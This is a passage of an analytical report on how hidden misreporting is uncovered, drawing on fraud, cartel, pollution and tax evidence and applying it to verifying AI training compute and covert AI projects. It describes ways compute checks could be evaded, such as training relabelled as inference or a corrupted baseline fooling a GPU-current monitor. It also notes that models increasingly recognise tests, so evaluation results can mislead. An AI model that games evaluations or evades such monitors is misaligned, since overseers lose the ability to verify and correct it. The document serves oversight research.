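In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 break down like this:

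| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Median duration of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 1.4 years |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 1.2 years |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 0.8 years |
| Media | 13.2% | 1.3 years |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 1.2 years |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 1.7 years |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 1.9 years |
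| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.1 years |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 1.2 years |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.4 years |

Employees exposed more of the frauds than any other single group, but outside investigators (short sellers, analysts, journalists, shareholders and law firms) together exposed 48%. Auditors and the SEC, who have a legal duty to look, together exposed 17%. Journalists mattered more in the biggest scandals, and the media's share rose to 23.5% when Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of the fines and settlements.

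The figure for short sellers is partly guesswork, because they openly exposed only five of the 22 cases credited to them. The researchers credited them with the other 17 because bets against those companies had risen unusually sharply in the three months before the news broke. Such bets suggest that somebody expected trouble, but don't show that they told anyone. Employees may also have secretly tipped off some of the journalists, which would make the true share for insiders higher.

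Money seems to encourage insiders to report fraud. An American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and it often applies in health care because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds at healthcare companies, compared with 14% in other industries. There were only 17 healthcare cases, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after accounting for other differences between industries.

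Without a reward, people who speak up usually lose more than they gain. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Auditors also had a reason to stay quiet. Half of those who exposed a client lost that client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds someone else exposed.

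### Thefts that employers want to find

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds from 143 countries and territories, all investigated by ACFE members. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55). Most of the other tips came from customers, suppliers or anonymous sources.

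The median fraud lasted 12 months. A third ended within six months. Only 5% continued for more than five years, compared with seven of the twelve famous concealments. Financial statement fraud, the kind WorldCom committed, lasted a median of 24 months but made up only 6% of the sample.

Frauds uncovered by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 8 months for those found when staff reconciled accounts, 12 months for those found through tips and 24 months for those the police reported to the organisation. This doesn't prove that monitoring would have caught the longer frauds any earlier, since it may mainly catch simple, repetitive thefts. Frauds also lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report suspicions and 17 months at those without one, but organisations with a reporting system probably have other good controls as well.

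ACFE's figures are an uncertain guide to cases like Volkswagen's. About 90% of its cases involved somebody stealing or misusing an employer's assets, so the employer wanted to know. When managers or ministers run the concealment, an employee who reports it to a supervisor may be telling one of the people responsible. ACFE also relies on its members to volunteer cases, so the sample is not random.

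### The yearly chance of catching a cartel

Cartels, which are groups of rival companies that secretly agree on matters such as prices, hide an agreement rather than an amount. But economists have used them to estimate the chance of detection in any one year, which the fraud samples don't provide. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a given price-fixing cartel each year. Their data covered 1961 to 1988, according to *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, which describes such estimates as relatively scarce.

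They based the estimate on how long the cartels had lasted before the authorities caught them. A simplified example shows why this method gives only a maximum. Suppose that each year the authorities catch 10% of the surviving cartels and another 5% fall apart without anyone noticing. In total 15% disappear each year, so the average cartel lasts:

1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 years

The cartels that authorities catch last 6.7 years on average. This average would be the same whether authorities caught 15% of cartels a year and none fell apart, or caught fewer and enough others fell apart to bring the total to 15%. An economist who sees only prosecuted cartels cannot distinguish these two cases, and can conclude only that the yearly chance of detection is at most 15%.

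Even a 15% annual chance of detection leaves cartels plenty of time to profit. If none fell apart on their own, about 44% would still be running undetected after five years (0.85^5), and about 20% after ten.

*Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports a rule of thumb that cartels last about five to eight years. Average durations of about 5.9 years (1 ÷ 0.17) to 7.7 years (1 ÷ 0.13) would fit that rule, but it adds only a little support because it also rests partly on old data.

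Many competition authorities now offer leniency to cartel members who confess. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, analysed more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that a stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up. Because their sample contains only prosecuted cartels, the result doesn't show whether the policy exposed cartels that prosecutors would otherwise have missed.

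### The cases that nobody found

The whistleblower study omits frauds that nobody caught and frauds that companies stopped before the public heard of them, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. Omitting the second group may make auditors look worse than they are. Auditors were the first to expose only 16 of the 216 frauds in the study, although American law required all of these companies to have an annual audit. But the study doesn't count cases in which an auditor persuaded a client to correct its accounts before publication.

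Missing cases also distort the detection lags, because a concealment that began in 2015 can be on a list of famous cases only if someone exposed it within 11 years. A fleet that started falsifying its catches that year and has hidden them as well as the Soviet Union did would still be missing. This bias can make detection seem to get faster over time, as it does among the twelve famous cases, where the lag falls from 45 years for Soviet whaling to nine months for Luckin.

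The data also leave out false alarms. Dyck and colleagues discarded 285 of the 501 lawsuits against large companies in their initial sample, mostly because the accusations seemed groundless. If journalists accused ten companies of fraud and were right about all ten, while short sellers accused 100 and were right about 20, the short sellers would get credit for twice as many frauds, even though four in five of their accusations were wrong.

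The same three economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both Enron and WorldCom, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. When the firm failed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and other people also examined these companies more closely. Any fraud they were hiding was therefore more likely to come out.

In an invented example, frauds come to light over the same period at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies. If both groups were equally likely to commit fraud and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, then 9% of the other companies were also committing fraud, and normal checks caught only a third of them. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, normal checks caught less than a third.

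Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. A 2014 version of the paper put the detected share at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

These estimates would overstate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. They may have been, since the whistleblower study cites evidence that the quality of Andersen's audits had declined before Enron collapsed. The claim that most corporate fraud goes undetected is therefore better supported than any exact percentage.

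### Do secrets leak when more people know them?

Every extra person who knows a secret is another possible insider. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula to show that huge supposed conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have fallen apart quickly. Suppose N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year. According to Grimes, the chance that it comes out within t years is:

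L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The part 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of the N people exposes the secret in a given year. The rest of the formula accumulates that risk over t years.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. He used the lowest of his three results, about 4.09 in a million per person per year, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

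| | 30,000 people for 20 years | 50 people for 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone exposes the secret in a given year | 11.55% | 0.02% |
| That chance multiplied by the number of years | 2.31 | 0.0004 |
| Chance that the secret comes out | 1 − e^(−2.31) ≈ 90% | About 0.04% |

The larger group is about the size of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, by the lower estimates of its staff. The smaller one could be a team of engineers or accountants. The highest of Grimes's three values for p, which came from the FBI case, raises the smaller group's risk to 2.4%, so under the model it would still probably keep its secret.

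The 90% figure is much less informative than it looks. Grimes counted 30,000 people in the NSA case, took six years as the time to exposure and set the chance of exposure by then at 50%. For any group of 30,000, the chance that the secret survives therefore halves every six years by assumption:

(1/2)^(20 ÷ 6) ≈ 10%

So the 90% simply restates what Grimes assumed about one case.

Nobody knows how many people knew that secret either. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the 30,000 is the NSA's entire workforce. Grimes overcounted deliberately, because a larger group lowers the estimated chance that any one person leaks. But the model is no longer cautious if the user also counts the entire staff of the next organisation. Most of Biopreparat's employees knew little about the programme. If only 500 knew enough to expose it,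 the model's probability of exposure within 20 years drops from 90% to 4%.

All three of Grimes's secrets came out, so his data include no secrets that stayed hidden. He accepts that this might make his estimate of p too high, but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere more than compensate. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that three cases are too few and too different from one another. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, described their work openly in scientific journals.

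The model also assumes that any leak exposes the concealment. Hagen argues that leaks often fail to convince anyone, and several of the twelve famous cases support him. A HealthSouth vice president filed a formal complaint more than three years before the fraud became public, and a Soviet biologist complained to his government about illegal whaling decades before it became public.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that people decide independently whether to talk. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so within a year is:

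1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Now suppose that fear keeps all of them silent in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth each has a 1% chance of talking. Each person's average yearly chance of talking is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak in a randomly chosen year is only about 10%, because nearly all the leaks happen in the same few years. Soviet whaling looked more like this. The biologists who had kept the real figures said nothing in public for decades, and then several came forward soon after the Soviet Union collapsed.

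Robbins also found a mathematical error in how the model handles a group that shrinks over time. The error doesn't affect the two calculations above, where the number of people stays constant. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a more general formula that avoids this error but still treats leaks as independent.

In ACFE's data, how long a fraud lasted depended more on the perpetrator's rank than on the number of people involved. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether one, two, or three or more people took part. It lasted 8 months when the perpetrator was an ordinary employee and 23 months when it was an owner or executive. Groups of three are a poor test of a model built for thousands of people, but accomplices may help defeat a company's checks as well as increase the risk that someone talks. An executive can also block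 an investigation, as WorldCom's finance chief tried to do.

### Which channel suits which concealment?

None of these larger samples shows which channels best uncover each method of concealment. ACFE counts how fraudsters concealed their fraud, most often by creating false documents, but it doesn't break down its detection figures by method. The government bodies in its sample were victims of fraud by their own staff, not states hiding something from outsiders. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the famous cases, with only a few for each method.

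American tax data, which cover the whole country, show far less misreporting of income that someone else also reports. Third-party records exposed the hidden tuna catch and Wirecard's missing cash. They were much less useful for detecting false LIBOR submissions, because many of the submitted rates were for loans that nobody had made.

An investigator usually needs a record of the individual item to expose relabelling, because the total may be correct. Tag numbers exposed two of the mislabelled Soviet humpbacks, and individual journal entries exposed WorldCom's relabelled costs. Market totals were not enough to determine how much of the missing tuna the captains had logged as bigeye.

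A firm that complies only during tests can be caught by measurements taken at other times. Researchers caught Volkswagen this way, in the clearest case of its kind. But the English diesel litigation shows that a gap between test and road results may not be enough to prove deliberate cheating, so investigators may also need the software or an insider.

Undeclared sites are the hardest to find by checking paperwork. Insiders were crucial in Iraq and the Soviet Union, and air sampling detected CFC-11 because the gas escaped. State intelligence helped inspectors follow up leads in Iraq in 1991, but it also produced false alarms about Iraq in 2003 and about the tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. In both cases, people had to visit the sites to settle the question.

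## What makes self-reports more truthful?

The famous cases show how people exposed false reports, but not what would have made the reports true. Finding that out requires changing the checks on some firms but not others, then comparing what the two groups report. Economists and the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, ran such an experiment on 473 industrial plants in 2009 and 2010.

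### Auditors the plant did not choose

Gujarat requires many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, as Wirecard chose and paid EY, so an auditor who reports high readings may lose the client. Auditors of AI companies would face the same conflict if the companies hired them. Plants in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably hadn't taken all the samples they reported.

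Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a random half of the plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

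The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both sets of rules.

The results were striking for the soot and dust in boiler exhaust, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. This table gives the share of readings that fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

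| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Auditors reported only 7% of the readings from plants under the old rules as above the limit, while rechecks found 59% above it. If the auditors' readings had clustered below the limit for an innocent reason, such as plants cleaning their exhaust just enough to comply or officials setting the limit at a level that most plants already met, the rechecks would have clustered there too.

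Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules, compared with about 5% under the new rules. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

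Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity or water in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters therefore risked the most by reporting honestly.

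### Which change made the difference?

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed other groups with only some of the changes, and they had too few plants for that.

Some of the changes might not have worked alone. If plants had kept choosing their own auditors, those known for leniency would still have won business, even with occasional rechecks. Higher pay without rechecks might have given auditors more money for the same invented readings. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would have had a reason to skip them.

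The evidence for individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Readings under these rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges rechecked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

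The new rules made plants' reports more accurate but did not get more plants to report. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and under the old rules the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file.

### Why opposite interests make collusion harder

The plant pays its auditor, so both may gain from a false report. An employer and an employee, however, often have conflicting interests in how wages are reported. The employee pays less tax if the employer reports lower wages, but the employer wants to report them in full because it can usually deduct them from its own taxable profit.

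Suppose an employer and an employee agree to leave $10,000 of wages off the books. The employee, taxed at 20%, saves $2,000, but the employer, taxed at 25%, loses a deduction worth $2,500. Together they are $500 worse off, so even the employee's entire savings wouldn't cover the employer's loss.

A homeowner who pays a builder $10,000 usually can't deduct the payment. If the builder hides it and saves $2,000 in tax, he can offer a $1,000 discount for cash, and both gain. An employer and employee could also gain by hiding wages if the employee's tax rate were higher than the employer's. But a large employer would have to trust everyone who handled the payroll to keep quiet.

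A third party's records are a much better check on a self-report when the third party would lose by falsifying them. Luckin's invented sales went through people and firms with ties to the company, so their records offered little protection.

Americans misreport far less of the income that others also report, which fits this explanation, but sole traders might differ from employees in other ways. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides stronger evidence from Denmark. Tax officials there thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

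An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put evasion at 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so evasion overall was low:

(0.95 × 0.3%) + (0.05 × 37%) ≈ 2%

The audits and letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported. This is what we would expect if third-party records already left people little room to cheat.

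The newest American estimates, in the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), put the tax lost through underreporting on individual returns at $381 billion, including $179 billion (47%) from income with little or no outside reporting. But the IRS assumed that people were as honest in 2022 as in its audits for 2014 to 2016, so the estimates can't show whether honesty has changed since. The agency was due to publish an update in autumn 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*, it had still not appeared by mid-November 2026.

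### Cleaner air every sixth day

Measuring all the time also makes reports more truthful. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the fine particles in each county's air. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. Measuring every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, so many sites used the cheaper schedule. The EPA publishes the measurement dates a year ahead.

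*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. The air near 1,193 sites that took measurements every sixth day held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. There was no such gap near sites that measured every day. When a site on the six-day schedule closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on what had been monitoring days and barely changed on the rest. It seems that someone had been holding pollution down on the days when the monitor was on.

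A gap of 1.6% is small, but it exceeded 7% after months in which a county's average was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a county's monitor records an average of 14.5, and pollution is 7% higher on the five days it misses:

(14.5 + 5 × 14.5 × 1.07) ÷ 6 ≈ 15.3

The county would appear to meet the limit while exceeding it, even though every reading was accurate. But the limit applies to a three-year average, and the gap was that large only at certain times.

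Zou suspects that local governments played a part, because factories rarely see the previous month's readings. Cities were about 10% more likely to begin a public pollution warning on a monitoring day, a difference of roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy. The pattern is hard to explain by chance, but it doesn't show what any official intended. The satellite also passes over only once a day and measures the whole column of air, so the gap at ground level may differ somewhat.

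Daily measurement might not be necessary. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. Random dates would also make it harder to prepare for measurements, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one would cost more to run.

### Machines that report by themselves

China's central government judged local officials partly on pollution, which gave them a reason to understate it. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, by Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022), shows that when cities switched to automatic monitors, reported particle pollution rose immediately and stayed higher. Because cities switched on different dates, a real increase in pollution is unlikely to explain these rises. The earlier figures were probably too low, although the new monitors could also have read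 higher than the old ones.

In China, as in Gujarat, better information seems to have changed behaviour as well as reports. *Informed Enforcement* finds that after the country introduced real-time monitors, officials took more action against local firms, chose their targets better and reduced pollution overall.

Someone still has to run the machines. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports that Chinese cities have awarded contracts to the firms that run their monitoring stations, and that air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing. The cities had not chosen these firms as their monitors, so a city can still do favours for a monitor that someone else assigned. Officials young enough to be promoted gave the firms more business after the monitoring reform, but those aged 58 and over did not.

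An operator can also switch a monitor off when pollution is high. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental Self-Monitoring?*, test for this in the United States by checking whether a monitor's missing days coincide with the local government's own pollution warnings. They applied the method to a monitor in Jersey City that officials may have shut down deliberately during a huge traffic jam in 2013.

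### OPEC's second set of figures

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) can't inspect or punish the governments that report their oil output to it. Its members agree to limit output to keep prices up, but each can earn more by secretly pumping extra. OPEC's monthly report therefore gives two output figures for most members. One comes from the government. The other is an average of estimates from "secondary sources", such as trade publications and consultancies, which use evidence like tanker movements. OPEC uses this second figure to judge whether members have kept to their limits.

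An OPEC member would have to mislead several organisations at once to pass off a false output figure. But organisations that rely on the same tanker data can make the same error, and those data miss oil that a country refines and burns at home. The members also choose which organisations to use as sources, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. In 2022 OPEC and its allies stopped using data from the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries had founded.

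Governments sometimes want to report a high figure. When OPEC was negotiating cuts from recent output in 2016, a higher starting point would have given a member a higher limit, and Iraq complained that outside estimates of its production were too low. An outside estimate is useful whether a member wants to overstate or understate its output, because the estimate doesn't depend on the member's incentives.

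### From small plants to states

The plants in Gujarat were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million invested in each. A large company's auditors may need months to learn its books, so assigning new ones every year could make audits worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Their experiment also lasted only two years, which may not have been long enough for auditors and the people who rechecked their work to start colluding.

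The tax results may not apply to people with the most to hide. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) argues that random audits cannot measure evasion by the very wealthy, because the samples include too few of them and auditors miss sophisticated schemes. A large company can also create records that appear to come from third parties by routing transactions through firms it secretly controls.

The evidence is weakest for national governments. Gujarat's plants, Danish taxpayers and Chinese cities all answer to a government that can demand records and impose penalties. A national government answers to no such authority, and it may control the banks, utilities and companies whose records would expose it. Records kept abroad are harder for it to change, as Japan found when Australia's government commissioned a study of tuna sales, although those sales took place in Japan's own markets. Beijing could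 install monitors in Chinese cities without their consent, but the IAEA needs Iran's consent to return to the bombed enrichment plants.

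## Which lessons carry over to AI compute?

AI developers, like Gujarat's factories, are the main source of figures about their own activity. One such figure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Lawmakers use it as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model.

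### Who has to report training compute?

As of December 2026, several laws use compute thresholds, including these three:

| Law | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers notify the European Commission and keep records that include the training compute |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers publish a report on each new model, and large companies also publish a safety framework |
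| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Large companies have duties similar to California's |

The two American laws are mainly about safety, and the compute figure matters because it decides which developers they cover.

A developer can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of their top speed they achieved. The other starts from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

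6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The Commission can demand a developer's documents and evaluate the model itself, but none of the three laws requires an outsider to measure the compute. An American executive order in June 2026 did not add a federal duty to share information about the latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

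Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But the auditor's task is to monitor model safety, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, doesn't mention compute. The accord behind the deadline is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

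The companies will hire their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California's legislature has passed a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification might keep out incompetent auditors, but it wouldn't by itself change who pays them. Investigations are also expensive. According to Stan, the evaluator METR used about $400,000 of AI credits, which OpenAI paid for, to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

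### A hundred thousand chips

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The company declares 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP as training, just below the American thresholds. The other 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP may all be inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' questions and uses the same chips, or some of it may be mislabeled training. If 5% of that 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP was used to train the same model, the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

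An inspector who counted the chips and read the electricity meter could confirm a total of about 3.1 × 10^26 operations without learning which explanation was true. WorldCom's total spending was also correct, and its auditors had to check individual entries to find the relabelled costs.

The total is also uncertain. The chips would have performed 2.3 × 10^26 operations at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. The difference between them is larger than the declared training run, so a balance check that relies on a guess about utilisation could miss a hidden run as large as the declared one.

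### Buildings and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of power, and a utility company usually has its own record of the electricity they use. If each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts. An inspector who found that much demand at a site with only 50,000 declared chips would have good reason to ask questions.

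The closest precedent is the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*. The British could work out its weight, which the treaty limited, from how deep it sat in the water. But compute laws limit operations, and working those out from electricity use requires knowing the type of chip. If a newer chip performs twice as many operations for the same electricity, an analyst who assumes the older chip will be wrong by a factor of two.

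Heat is also less informative than a gas such as CFC-11. Scientists who found too much CFC-11 in the air had detected the regulated chemical itself, but a warm roof can result from training, inference or ordinary cloud computing. Satellite analysts had the same problem with Soviet fermenters and with the Iraqi plant at Tarmiya, which they noticed but misidentified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

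Sensors closer to the chips may be able to distinguish training from inference. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a graphics processing unit (GPU), the main type of AI chip. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (inference and idling) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when he used five strategies to disguise it. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

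This is good evidence that physical measurements can sometimes check the label as well as the total. It is much less clear whether the method would work across a data centre. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 270,000 a day (100,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8). One alarm is too little data to estimate a reliable rate. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because training a large model occupies thousands of chips at once, but they would need to test this.

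The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording set off constant alarms, but a corrupted one could make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The IAEA reduces a similar risk by taking its own first samples at a nuclear plant. Inspectors of AI data centres would probably have to supervise the first recording too.

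### Chip sales and cloud bills

Investigators found the hidden tuna catch by comparing what boats declared with what markets sold. Inspectors could compare the number of chips a developer declares with manufacturers' sales records in the same way. If a manufacturer shipped 100,000 chips to a company that declared 60,000, someone would have to account for the other 40,000.

Unlike a tuna, which is eaten once, a chip works for years and can change hands in that time. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. The first sales record would still name the original buyer, so a chip register would have to record every later sale and lease to stay useful.

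Cloud bills are better evidence of use. A cloud company wants to charge for every hour and its customer wants to pay for as few as possible, so a false total is less likely, as with wages in the Danish tax study. But neither needs to care whether the invoice says "training" or "inference", so the label is less trustworthy than the total. A bill is also weaker evidence if the cloud company owns part of the developer, and there may be no bill if the developer owns its data centres.

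### What the smuggling cases show

The best existing record of hidden compute comes from American prosecutions for smuggling AI chips to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including co-founder Wally Liaw. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the direction of Liaw and a colleague, and at least $510 million of servers were diverted to China (Broadband Breakfast, *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China*).

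The government's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that the scheme used false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". If so, the inspectors accepted the servers they were shown without establishing that these were the real equipment, much as HealthSouth's auditors accepted an invoice without visiting the clinic. Independent inspectors could test a random sample of servers to see whether they work.

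One of the three defendants, a contractor called Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to the indictment, as reported in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023, so almost two and a half years passed before anyone was publicly charged. Another defendant, Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large.

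Other cases follow a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that appeared legitimate, stopovers in Southeast Asia and altered packaging. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that the owner of a California technology company was arrested in October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. He has not been convicted.

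Shipments of this size could matter for training. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, then $510 million would buy 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, the chips would perform about 4.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, four times the European threshold. They would reach 10^26 in about seven months.

That calculation assumes somebody gathered all the chips in one place, and the charges are about where the servers went, not what they computed. The cases are strong evidence that people will hide AI hardware when a rule makes it valuable, but not that anyone has hidden a training run. They also can't show how much smuggling the authorities missed.

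### What a model's performance can reveal

A model that seems too capable for its declared training compute is a statistical anomaly, like a LIBOR submission that looked too low. In both cases, whether something looks anomalous depends on what the analyst compares it with.

Suppose a new model performs as well as one that took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train two years ago. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, the new model should have taken about 1 × 10^26 FLOP. If they cut it to a third each year, it should have taken 0.44 × 10^26. A declared figure of 0.9 × 10^26 would look slightly low in the first case and surprisingly high in the second. Better training data could also change the expected figure.

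Scher (2026) concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that unexplained gains in performance can justify an investigation but can't provide definitive evidence. He notes that researchers lack a strong basis for predicting performance from what goes into training. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so their results may be misleading for the same reason that Volkswagen's were. An evaluator can't test a model without access to it, so testing is no use against a project that is entirely secret.

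### Insiders, when AI does the work

Insiders supplied much of the proof in the Soviet cases, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert AI projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Employees, who can earn a reward, have exposed a high share of American healthcare frauds, which gives this proposal some support.

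For now, a frontier AI project needs skilled people. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are worth monitoring, although the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom he counts. But AI companies are trying to automate this work, and a project with fewer staff has fewer potential whistleblowers.

In the earlier example, 1,000 people who each had a 0.1% yearly chance of revealing a secret, independently of one another, gave a 63% chance of a leak within a year. With 50 people, the chance is about 5%:

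1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

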